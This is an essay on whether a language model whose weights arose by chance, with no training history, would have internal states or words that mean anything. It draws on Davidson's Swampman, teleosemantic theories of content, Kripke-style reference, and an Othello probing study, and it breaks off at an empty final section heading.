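# Swampman and language models: would trained weights without a training history mean anything?

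## What is Swampman, and what would a model like him be?

Swampman is a character in a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. He is an exact physical double of Davidson, created by accident when lightning strikes a tree in a swamp. Davidson held that this double would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by the sounds he made, although nobody who met him could tell him from the original. Philosophers have since used the case to test theories of how thoughts and words come to be about things.

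The same thought experiment applies to a language model, an AI system that produces text. Suppose a file identical to a trained model's came about by chance, without any training. Would anything that happened inside this model, or any sentence it produced, be about the world?

### Content and misrepresentation

The content of a thought or a word is what it is about or what it means. Whether a belief that today is sunny is true depends on its content and the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example of content that doesn't fit the thing it is applied to. Out of the corner of your eye, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street, and you see it as a cat. Your brain state is aimed at the paper on this occasion, but its content is cat, so it misrepresents the paper. This is a mistake only because the brain state already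 had cats as its content, since the physics of paper, light and neurons involves no error. For this reason, many philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it could misrepresent.

The state's content can't simply be whatever caused it, because the paper caused it and the state is not about paper. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this problem in the 1980s. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells a version in which a horse in poor light sets off the brain activity that dogs usually set off. If causes alone fixed content, the activity would be about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, so it would never be wrong.

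A historical theory of content is one on which the content of a state or word depends partly on how it came about. Many theories are of this kind, including Davidson's. On such a theory, the state might be about cats because of what evolution or learning shaped it to do, or because of the things its owner encountered while acquiring it.

### Davidson's case

The Swampman case appears in Davidson's essay "Knowing One's Own Mind". Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, Davidson's own subject, which concerns how one could work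 out from scratch what a stranger's words mean.

The thought experiment requires Swampman's resemblance to Davidson to be a coincidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, no god made Swampman and no machine copied him from Davidson, so nothing explains the resemblance.

Davidson wrote that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". Recognising a friend means knowing again someone you already knew, and Swampman has never met anybody. He cannot remember the house. He also cannot mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because he did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning, or any other. Davidson could not see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

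On nearly any view, Swampman cannot remember a past he did not have, and he is wrong, or at least not right, when he takes himself to be going home. The step from "he remembers nothing" to "he thinks nothing" is contested, because a man with total amnesia still has thoughts about the chair in front of him.

Davidson supports that step with a general claim that causal interactions between people and their surroundings connect words and thoughts to things. If seeing the moon, and only that, leads someone to hold a sentence true, the sentence is likely to mean something like "there's the moon". Many words have no such direct link (a person can learn "moon" without seeing it), but Davidson thought that language and thought as a whole must rest on links of this kind, and a newly formed Swampman has none. He compared thoughts to sunburn. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, yet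 only one has sunburn, because the sun caused only that person's condition. The sunburn is still a state of the skin. Davidson argued that a thought can likewise be a state of the head even though its causes are part of what makes it that thought.

Davidson allows in a footnote that a creature created by accident could eventually think. Swampman would only need enough time to acquire a causal history with the things around him.

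Davidson claimed no originality for the device, and others had used it earlier. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a population of animals (rabbits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that coalesce into existence by accident. His argument was about biological function rather than thought or meaning. He was arguing against a theory on which what a heart is for depends on why hearts are there. Boorse thought we could still say what the parts of these accidental animals were for, so he concluded that the theory was wrong.

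Ruth Millikan applied the case to the mind and drew the opposite conclusion. *What really lives in the swamp*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, traces her version to page 93 of a 1984 book. In it, randomly moving molecules come together to form your exact double, which has no beliefs, intentions, fears or hopes. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) compares that passage with Davidson's and points out that the two reach the same verdict for different reasons. Davidson cared that Swampman has no personal past, and so has never learned or encountered anything. Millikan cared more that he has no evolutionary past, since on her view thoughts need functions that come from selection.

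### The chance duplicate

A language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program cuts a text into short pieces, turns the pieces into numbers, and combines these with the weights by multiplication and addition in a series of layers. It then calculates a probability for every piece that might come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights determine what the program does with an input, and the same program with other weights would write differently or produce gibberish.

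A model's weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. A training program runs the model on passages from an enormous body of text, compares the model's probabilities with the piece of text that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. Developers usually add later rounds of training with other goals, which also change the weights in many small steps. The saved file holds the final weights but no log of the steps that led to them, and the program that runs the model doesn't need one.

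A chance duplicate is a weight file that is identical to a trained model's but arose by accident, with no causal link to that model. For example, electrical noise might fill a disk with random bits that happen to match the trained file. If the same program runs both files with the same input and the same random seed (the number that determines the program's random draws), the outputs are identical. This assumes a set-up that adds numbers in the same order every time, because real hardware sometimes varies the order between runs, which changes the rounding.

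Two similar cases fall outside the definition. The first is a copy of a trained model's weights, which is causally linked to the training because someone copied the bits. The second is a random file selected for its match to a trained model. If an engineer generated many random files and kept one because it matched, the trained model would be part of that file's history.

Landau and Keren also apply Swampman to language models, but they discuss ordinary trained models. These did not evolve, so a theory that grounds content in evolution alone can't easily attribute content to them. Landau and Keren ask whether learning, design or a role within the system could ground content instead. A trained model at least has a training history, while the chance duplicate has neither that nor an evolutionary history.

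### How improbable it is, and why that matters little

A small model with 124 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, is a file of 1.984 billion bits. If each bit were set by a fair coin flip, the chance of getting exactly this file would be one in 2 to the power 1.984 billion, or roughly one in 10 to the power 597 million. A machine that had made a billion random files every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10 to the power 27 by now.

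Other files would behave identically to the exact file, so the chance of getting any one of them is higher than the chance of getting that file. Suppose the model has 12 layers, each with 3,072 hidden units, which are intermediate values that the layer computes and then adds together with various weightings. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the file but leaves the sums the same, apart from rounding. The units of one layer can be ordered in 3,072! ways (3,072 × 3,071 × ... × 1), or about 10 to the power 9,381. Twelve layers together allow about 10 to the power 112,600 equivalent files, which changes the odds from one in 10 to the power 597.2 million to one in 10 to the power 597.1 million. Even if half the bits of every weight made no difference, the exponent would still be near 299 million.

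So nobody will ever find a chance duplicate, but one is possible in a way that Swampman may not be. Millikan reports biologists' objection that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form from just mixing the right ingredients, because the parts will not stick together without long chains of reactions in the right order. She then considers a route that physics seems to permit, decomposition in reverse, and finds that the resulting Swampman would himself run backwards, with light leaving his eyes and memories of what he was about to do. Bits avoid these problems because a random source can produce any one string as easily as any other of the same length.

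The duplicate will never exist, but it is still worth considering because a theory of what content consists in has consequences for imaginary cases too. Every working language model has both its weights and the past that produced them, so no example from practice will show which of them content depends on. The duplicate has the weights without the past. *What really lives in the swamp* defends such fantastical cases by comparing them to experiments in which a frog is shown a cardboard cutout to find out which features set off its hunting. Just as the cutout can be useful without being prey, an imagined case can reveal which features an explanation relies on, whether or not the imagined thing is a genuine example of what the explanation is about.

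Millikan (1989) argued in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that fictional counterexamples do not refute a definition of the kind scientists give when they say that water is H2O. An accidental double's heart would look as if it had a purpose, much as fool's gold looks like gold. Similarly, red litmus paper is an excellent sign of acid, but turning litmus red is not what being an acid is. She added that she did not mean to rest her argument wholly on how unlikely accidental doubles are. That seems right. A historical theory must still give a verdict on Swampman, however improbable he is, but the verdict is not shown to be false because it seems odd.

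### Two differences from Swampman

Anyone can check whether two model files are exactly the same. The small model above takes up 248 million bytes, and a laptop can compare two files of that size in moments and get the same result a year later. No instrument could confirm that Swampman matches Davidson molecule for molecule. Davidson is also no longer there to compare, and the match would end as soon as Swampman took a breath.

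The other difference is that a file does nothing until someone runs it. Swampman starts dealing with the world at once, while the duplicate sits on a disk. If the duplicate has any internal states that might represent something, it has them only while a program is computing with its numbers. People wrote that program, and they also chose the table that pairs numbers with pieces of words, without which the output would be a string of integers. So although the duplicate's weights have no relevant history, the program and the table do, and a defender of historical theories may argue that this history matters. One could also imagine the program and the table arising by chance, in which case even the spelling of the output would be an accident.

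### Three questions to keep apart

The question "Does the duplicate mean anything?" combines several questions that can have different answers. Suppose someone runs the duplicate and the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" appears on the screen.

Do the model's internal states have content, meaning that some pattern of activity in its layers represents water or mountains and could be right or wrong about them? In machine learning, as Landau and Keren explain, "representation" usually means an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. The duplicate has representations in this sense, since it has the same encodings as the trained model. Philosophers also require that the encoding stand for something and be open to error.

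Some would say that the words in the duplicate's output might refer even if their source has no thoughts. "Water" is an English word with a long public history, and it might keep its reference, as a name does when a parrot learns it from its owner. Others would deny that the duplicate's marks are English words. Theories that trace reference back through a causal chain of uses bear on whether the output refers, but they need not settle whether anything inside the model has content.

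Readers can find the duplicate's output useful. A reader who takes the sentence as English gains a true belief about boiling water, and the duplicate's sentences are true as often as the trained model's if both are read as English. The source doesn't need to have content for its output to be useful in this way. For example, a forester can learn a tree's age from its rings, even though the rings don't refer to years. Whether a reader has reason to trust the sentence depends on what they know about the weights. Someone who knew only that the weights were random noise would have no reason to trust it, but someone who had compared the two files and found that they match would have as much reason as any user of the trained model.

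## Why do function-based theories deny the duplicate content?

The best-developed historical theories of content belong to a family called teleosemantics. On these theories, what a state is about depends on its function, or on the function of the system that makes or uses it, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Functions depend in turn on past selection or learning. The chance duplicate has no history of either, so on these theories its states have no function and are not about anything.

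This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that content needs functions. Philosophers turned to functions because correlation alone could not explain content.

### Why correlation is not enough

A state can't simply be about whatever causes it, because then it could never be wrong, even when the cause is the crumpled paper that looked like a cat. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a purely causal theory makes the state's content a list joined by "or", such as "cat or crumpled paper".

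Defining a state's content as whatever it correlates with best doesn't help. The brain state that cats usually cause correlates more closely with cat-shaped patterns of light on the retina than with cats, so by that definition it would be about the light. The problem is worse for language models, because a state that correlates with dogs correlates much more closely with the word "dog" and the words that tend to surround it.

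On a more promising repair, a state represents only what can cause it when the perceptual system is doing its job in good conditions. This requires an account of the system's job that doesn't appeal to anybody's purposes, because purposes already have content and the theory would be circular.

### Functions from past selection

The usual account of function is the selected-effects theory, which defines a heart's function as the effect of earlier hearts that helps explain why this one exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, and the noise did not. Those animals passed on the genes for building hearts, which is part of the reason why hearts exist today. The function of a heart is therefore to pump blood.

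Karen Neander's 1991 definition, written for physiology, has the same parts. Under it, an item's function is to do what items of its type did in the organism's ancestors that added to their fitness and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that item.

On this definition, a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because of what earlier pineal glands did. A definition based on what the gland can do now would rule out this kind of failure, which a theory of misrepresentation has to allow for.

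The selection need not be evolutionary. Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske all allow functions that come from learning or from the spread of cultural items. Justin Garson goes further and argues that differential retention is enough. On his view, selection occurs whenever some items in a system persist because of what they do while others disappear, even if nothing reproduces. Garson was thinking of connections in the brain, but his proposal matters for neural networks too, because their weights don't reproduce either.

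### From functions to content

In Dretske's theory, a state indicates that something is so only if it is so and, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is one. Nothing can indicate falsely, so indication can't be representation, which can be false. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions. In the cases that interested him most, the function comes from learning. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar when a tone sounds. Some state in its brain occurs with the tone, and conditioning gives that state control over the rat's paw because it occurs with the tone. The state then has the function of indicating the tone, so it misrepresents if a squeaking hinge sets it off.

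Neander also uses information in her theory, but she bases content on the features that a sensory system evolved to respond to. Toads have brain states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and toads with these states caught more flies. On her view, the states represent something small, dark and moving, so when a toad snaps at a pellet an experimenter rolls past it, its brain state is correct even though the toad gets no food.

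Millikan starts instead with the consumer, the system that uses the state. She asks what had to be true on the past occasions when the state helped its consumer do its job. The toad's tongue and stomach did their job only when the small dark thing was food, so the state represents food, and it is false when the thing is a pellet. Her essay "Biosemantics" (1989) gives a similar example about beavers, which slap the water with their tails as an alarm. Other beavers dive for cover, which helps them only if there is danger. The slap therefore means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

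These philosophers disagree about the pellet, but they would agree that if a toad formed by accident this morning, its brain state would have no function. The state would respond to pellets and flies as any other toad's does, but without a function, nothing would make one response right and another wrong.

### Does training count as selection?

No language model evolved, so on a teleosemantic theory, a trained model can have content only if training plays the role of natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that it does. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the text. Arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to stay, as traits that raise fitness do. On their account, the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its part in reducing the loss. They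 think the model's representations are its activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that the network computes as it processes an input.

Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random, while a training program changes each weight in the direction it calculates will reduce the loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right, since under the selected-effects theory a trait's function depends on why the trait persisted, regardless of how it first arose.

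A more serious difference is that natural selection works on a population of rivals that leave different numbers of descendants, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. If selection requires reproduction, training gives the weights no functions, and function-based theories must deny content to the trained model as well as its duplicate. On Garson's looser definition, training counts as selection because the parts of the network that reduce the loss persist while the program overwrites the rest. So the teleosemantic case for content in trained models depends on a disputed definition of selection.

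Even if training gives a model's states functions, it is unclear why those functions should concern dogs or mountains, since training measured only how well the model predicted text.

### Two routes from text to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (draft April 2023, published February 2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model's states can be about things outside language, regardless of how human readers interpret them, if the states meet two conditions. The states must stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that meeting these conditions would not show that a model has a mind, understands language or is conscious.

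Coelho Mollo and Millière think the informational condition is the easier one to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their text contains information about it, and a model acquires some of that information in training. The model's connection to the world is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that all the connections of a model trained on text are indirect, which is not true of any animal.

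Their main argument that language models meet the selection condition relies on fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. A June 2025 draft gives a simple example. Judges choose the more truthful answer from each pair, and training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. The parts of the network that persist are those that helped produce true answers by carrying information about the world, so they acquire the function of carrying it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the model need not be very accurate. A model that often makes things up can still have states whose function is to track the facts, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

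Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it gave content to models that were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and content are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive output without any. This answers the objection as Grindrod put it, but the result is still surprising. A model could write the same true sentence before and after fine-tuning, and a state about the world would have helped produce it only the second time.

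Their second, more tentative route is pre-training, the initial training on text prediction. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations, so a network with a limited number of weights can often predict text better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. If it does, then training has selected some of its states because they track the situation, even though the program measured only prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière find this most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

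### What did training select for?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, accepts the teleosemantic framework for the sake of argument but reaches a different result. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which pieces of text appear together. After fine-tuning, they instead represent human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's ratings of the model's answers. On this account, the states do not represent the world itself at either stage, although the paper also argues that a system can show understanding without representing the world.

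The disagreement over fine-tuning is about cases in which the raters are wrong. Suppose most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and mark down answers that name Canberra. Fine-tuning will strengthen whatever leads the model to print "Sydney", because that answer matches what the raters believe. The resulting state is false if it is about Australia's capital, but correct if it is about what people believe. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people's beliefs about capitals mostly come from the facts, so over many thousands of ratings the truth does explain much of what the raters reward. Both explanations can be true, and the selected-effects theory gives no obvious way to choose between them. The same difficulty arises for the toad, since "food" and "something small, dark and moving" both fit its ancestors' successful meals.

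Developers also train models on coding tasks in which the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. Somebody wrote the tests, but nobody's opinion of the answer affects the reward. In these cases it is harder to maintain that training selects only for agreement with people. However, this training selects for writing programs that work, which is little evidence about whether any of the model's states represents Canberra.

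Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. The theory gained its credibility from cases of animals without language. Frogs whose fly detectors fired at shadows went hungry, so over many generations only frogs with reliable detectors survived. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing suitable language. Any contact the model has with the world comes from its human raters, and Cojocariu argues that this connection is borrowed, unlike the frog's direct dealings with flies. On Cojocariu's positive view, a child already has a connection to cats from meeting them before it learns the word "cat", and the word links up with that connection, whereas a model has only the words.

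Cojocariu has identified a real difference, but it's less clear that it matters to the theory. The selected-effects definition requires that an effect explain why something persisted, not that failure deprive the system of something it needs. Anyone who wanted to exclude language models on principle would have to add that only an organism's own needs can give rise to content, and that would be a new theory that needs its own defence.

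Neither objection shows that the duplicate has content. If the trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics or human beliefs, they do because training selected them for tracking those things, and nothing selected the duplicate's states for tracking anything. If Cojocariu is right, neither the trained model nor the duplicate has the connection to the world that reference requires.

### A worked example: the Othello model

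In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on one of 64 squares, and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. The training data was only lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without the rules or a description of the board. The model gave high probabilities to legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games for a model to memorise.

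To find out how, the researchers trained probes, small separate programs that read a particular fact from a network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes classified squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board. This did not yet show that the model used a board, because the activations might have contained only a record of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could work out the position. So the researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square as the probe read it, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. In another test, they left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on those games.

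Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move, and that changing a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine" changes the model's predictions to match. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests. One test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position, as it should if its internal board is coherent. Across board games, navigation tasks and logic puzzles, they found that models that did well on the earlier tests varied in how coherent their internal representations were.

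In the trained model, the pattern of activation that goes along with the square E4 being "mine" meets the informational condition. A game produces a list of moves, the list produces the activations, and the pattern appears when E4 holds a disc of the player to move. The pattern plausibly also meets the selection condition, because changes to the weights that made it follow E4 more closely improved the predictions and so were kept during training. That gives the pattern the function of tracking E4, so it misrepresents the board if it appears when E4 holds an opponent's disc. Nanda and colleagues caused a misrepresentation of this kind when they flipped a square by hand.

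The chance duplicate of this model produces the same pattern when given the same list of moves. The old probes decode the duplicate's activations exactly as well as the original's, and flipping E4 has the same effect on its predictions. But nobody ever changed the duplicate's weights, so no change was ever kept because it improved a prediction. The pattern therefore has no function, and the selection condition fails.

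The disjunction problem then returns. Suppose the pattern also appears in a few unusual positions where E4 belongs to the opponent. In the trained model these are mistakes, because training kept the pattern for its success in the other positions. The duplicate has no training history, so "E4 is mine" describes its pattern no better than "E4 is mine, or this is one of those unusual positions". On the second description, the duplicate never makes a mistake. A person may prefer the first description because it is simpler and more useful, but on a teleosemantic theory that person's preference does not determine what the pattern means.

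Millikan's approach gives the same result for a slightly different reason. In the trained model, the consumers of the E4 pattern are the later layers, which use it to work out the next move. The duplicate has the same later layers, but they are just as accidental as the pattern, so they have no function for it to help them perform. The program that runs the duplicate does have a history, but people wrote it to multiply numbers and print the result. It would do that equally well with any other weights, so its purpose gives this particular pattern no function.

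The Othello example has a weakness that also affects the trained model. In Othello the moves completely determine the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated fact about the list of moves, and it is hard to tell which of the two training selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello amount to a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. Someone who thinks that pre-trained models represent only patterns in text could accept every result above and say that the state represents a very intricate pattern of moves. The example shows how training could give a state a function, but it is weaker support for the claim that the function concerns anything outside the text.

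### Does the duplicate carry information?

Coelho Mollo and Millière call such a duplicate "Swamp LLM" in their 2025 draft. They think it fails both the selection condition and the informational condition, though failing the first is enough to deny it content. They argue that because it has no causal history, its states have no causal or informational relations to the world, at least at the moment of its creation. It also has no history of selection or learning, so there is no principled way to say which of its outputs are successes. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this.

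Their claim about information is too strong. If a glass tube of mercury formed by accident on a hillside, the mercury would still rise and fall with the temperature, and a hiker could read the temperature off it. On the rough definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state carries information about something if that thing causes it or if the two reliably occur together. The duplicate's E4 pattern meets this definition once someone runs the duplicate on the record of a real game. The game caused the record, the record causes the pattern, and the pattern reliably occurs with the position. Neither the duplicate nor a trained model carries such information before anyone runs it.

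Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about information that is not in the prompt, where the duplicate fails both conditions. Suppose someone types "The capital of Australia is" and both models print "Canberra". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the weights. The trained model's weights favour "Canberra" because people wrote that Canberra is the capital, and they wrote it because it is. If Australia had built its capital somewhere else, the training text and the trained model's weights would have been different, but the duplicate's weights would have been the same.

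Many states will depend on both sources. Even the E4 pattern relies on weights that fit the rules for turning over discs, and in the duplicate this fit is a coincidence. Given that fit, the pattern does depend on the moves in the prompt. So the duplicate carries a good deal of information about what its user types, but its agreement with the rest of the world is luck. It does not have the function of carrying either kind of information.

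Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a less extreme accident, suggested by an anonymous referee. One model goes through pre-training and fine-tuning, while another goes through only pre-training and happens to end up with exactly the same weights. On their account, the second model has whatever content pre-training can provide but lacks the content that the first model's states got from fine-tuning. Both models would print "Canberra" with the same probability, but the state that produces the word might be about Canberra only in the first.

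## Would the duplicate's words refer to anything?

Even if the duplicate's internal states have no content, the word "Canberra" on the screen might still refer to a city, just as the names in a book refer even though a printing press has no thoughts. However, most philosophers who defend reference in trained models rely on the history of the models' words, so their accounts, read strictly, imply that the duplicate's words refer to nothing. That conclusion is too sweeping, because although the weights have no history, people made the software that turns their results into words, type the prompts, and read the output.

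### How a name stays attached to its bearer

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a name's reference is passed along a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk to other people, and a speaker at the far end of the chain still refers to that man, even after forgetting where the name came from. Kripke was arguing against an older view, on which a name refers to whatever fits the description that a speaker associates with it. Many people have heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but couldn't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, and they still refer to Feynman when they use his name.

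The chain must start with someone fixing the name's reference by pointing at the thing or describing it. Speakers then pass the name on, and Kripke added that each person who picks it up must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) opens with an ant crawling across some sand and leaving a trail that, by chance, looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam held that the ant has not depicted Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict anything. A passer-by can see the trail as Churchill, but resemblance isn't enough to make it a picture of him. Putnam thought the trail wouldn't refer to Churchill even if it spelled out his name.

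Putnam's ant needs new luck for each picture it traces, whereas the duplicate needed luck only once and now prints good English whenever someone runs it. But this reliability doesn't create a causal chain between its words and things in the world. An ant whose nervous system happened to make it trace the same caricature of Churchill every morning would have no more connection to him than Putnam's ant has.

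### What training passes on

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants with a logic student called Luke. At a picnic, some ants happen to form the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke sends a text message with the same words. All he knows about Peano comes from a one-sentence article that makes this claim, which is false because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has still said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. The difference is that Luke's word has a history that leads back to Peano. His beliefs can't explain it, since the only substantial one fits Gödel.

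Mandelkern and Linzen use this case to answer the objection that a model trained only on strings of symbols can't connect those symbols to things. They argue that people have used the strings in the training text to refer to things, and that this history counts whether or not the model can access it. They leave the question open, since they think the answer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way, but they take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does.

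The duplicate converses in exactly the same way, but no training text connects it to anyone's use of "Peano". On this account, conversation is evidence of a chain but can't replace one, so the duplicate's conversation is misleading evidence.

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows what the duplicate lacks. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that seems the same as H2O. Before either planet had modern chemistry, people on both used the word "water", but on Earth it referred to H2O and on Twin Earth to XYZ. Suppose someone on each planet trains a model only on books from that period, and the two sets of books match letter for letter. With the same program and random seed, the two models would end up with identical weights. If words refer through their history, one model's "water" refers to H2O and the other's to XYZ. A chance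 duplicate matches both models equally well, so its weights can't determine which liquid its "water" refers to. The liquid around it might determine this, but only under a theory of reference that doesn't require a history.

### Does passing on a name require an intention?

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have the intention that Kripke required. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that it doesn't need one. People use most names automatically, so for later uses it is enough that they don't intend to depart from earlier usage. Picking up a name takes more, because something has to ensure that the new user will carry on the old use. An intention does this in people, but Koch argues that training does it in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as the training text uses them. Koch's claim is about what the words refer to, not what the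 model means by them, and it covers words such as "water", "tiger" and "money" as well as names.

The duplicate meets the condition on later uses, since it doesn't intend to depart from anything, but it fails the condition on picking up a name because nothing ensured that its use of "Canberra" would match ours, even though it does. Koch denies that "Kripke was a philosopher" is even a sentence of English when a random letter generator produces it.

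Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history does not generally ground its reference, even for people. Ostertag says that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. If John has paresis and José doesn't, it helps to know that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, history can explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because only H2O was there when people on Earth used the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was there every time as well. Something else has to contribute, and on Kripke's view that includes speakers' intentions. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other people's usage, but doubts that either condition holds.

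Ostertag's objection is good against the idea that history alone gave "water" its reference, but weaker against the idea that a model can borrow the word. Whatever made "water" pick out the liquid rather than the element had done so long before anyone trained a model, and a model that borrows the word may be able to borrow that reference too. People still dispute whether borrowing requires an intention, and Koch has a reasonable answer to that. None of this helps the duplicate, which has no history to borrow through. If Ostertag is right that history isn't enough, the duplicate is only less unusual, because the trained model's words are in doubt too.

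### Copied words and stored information

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald compare a model with a photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty copier, the name on the accidental copies still refers to Shakespeare, because it comes from a word somebody wrote. They call this derivative meaning.

Having meaning requires more of a sentence than of a word. A program that prints copies of single words picked at random from human text might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would refer, but Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words were arranged by chance. For a new sentence to have derivative meaning, the process that arranged its words must be sensitive to whether the original text was intelligible. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since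 a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

The duplicate's weights fail this test because they would be the same even if everyone had always written gibberish. None of the duplicate's words were copied from anyone's text, either. So far, the duplicate does worse than the program that picks words at random.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses a different idea, the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. In Evans's account, each name has a naming practice, a body of information that circulates among the people who use the name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all their names, and drops Evans's further requirement that a speaker intend to take part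 in the practice. As evidence, Grindrod points out that models can answer questions about a name's bearer, rephrase and expand their answers, and distinguish the names of people from those of places and organisations.

The duplicate would get the same score on every such test. If storing the right associations were enough to make something a consumer, the duplicate would be one too. But consumers depend on producers, and nobody who has ever been to Canberra contributed anything to the duplicate's weights. On an earlier theory of Evans's, which Koch also discusses, a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a speaker associates with it. For the duplicate, that source is electrical noise, so the theory implies that "Canberra" refers to noise, which it surely doesn't.

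Grindrod also applies Millikan's account of language, on which words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. A particular use of a word is meaningful if this usefulness helps explain why the word appeared. The usefulness of words does not help explain an ant's trail, or why the duplicate's weights favour "Canberra".

### New names

Training history also fails to explain what some of a trained model's words refer to. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and list some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but if the model followed the instructions, nobody had ever called him that. In a second task, a model draws a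 picture out of keyboard characters and names the picture's parts. No training text could refer to those parts, because they didn't exist before.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that such cases are easy to explain if models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because a model could then introduce a name as people do. On one view, interpretationism, anything has these states if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. The duplicate behaves exactly as the trained model does, so on this view it has them too. (Lederman and Mahowald cite Davidson as an interpretationist, although he denied that Swampman had any thoughts.)

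The duplicate would find some things easier to name than others. To name Robespierre, it would first have to single him out, and it can't do that with a description that uses the words "French Revolution" if those words don't refer. The parts of a drawing it has just made are there in the conversation, so it might be able to name a squiggle even if it couldn't name Robespierre or a city.

### Designers' intentions

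Wheeler offers an alternative in which reference depends on the intentions of a model's designers. Lederman and Mahowald consider a similar idea. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading still refers to that temperature because the maker intended every reading to work that way. They object that if one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second model's words meant anything.

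Nobody designed the duplicate's weights, so nobody intended anything by them. But people designed the program that runs the duplicate, and they intended the program's output to be English. That intention may help the duplicate's words refer to things if it covered any weights someone might load, but not if it covered only trained models.

### What the tokenizer supplies

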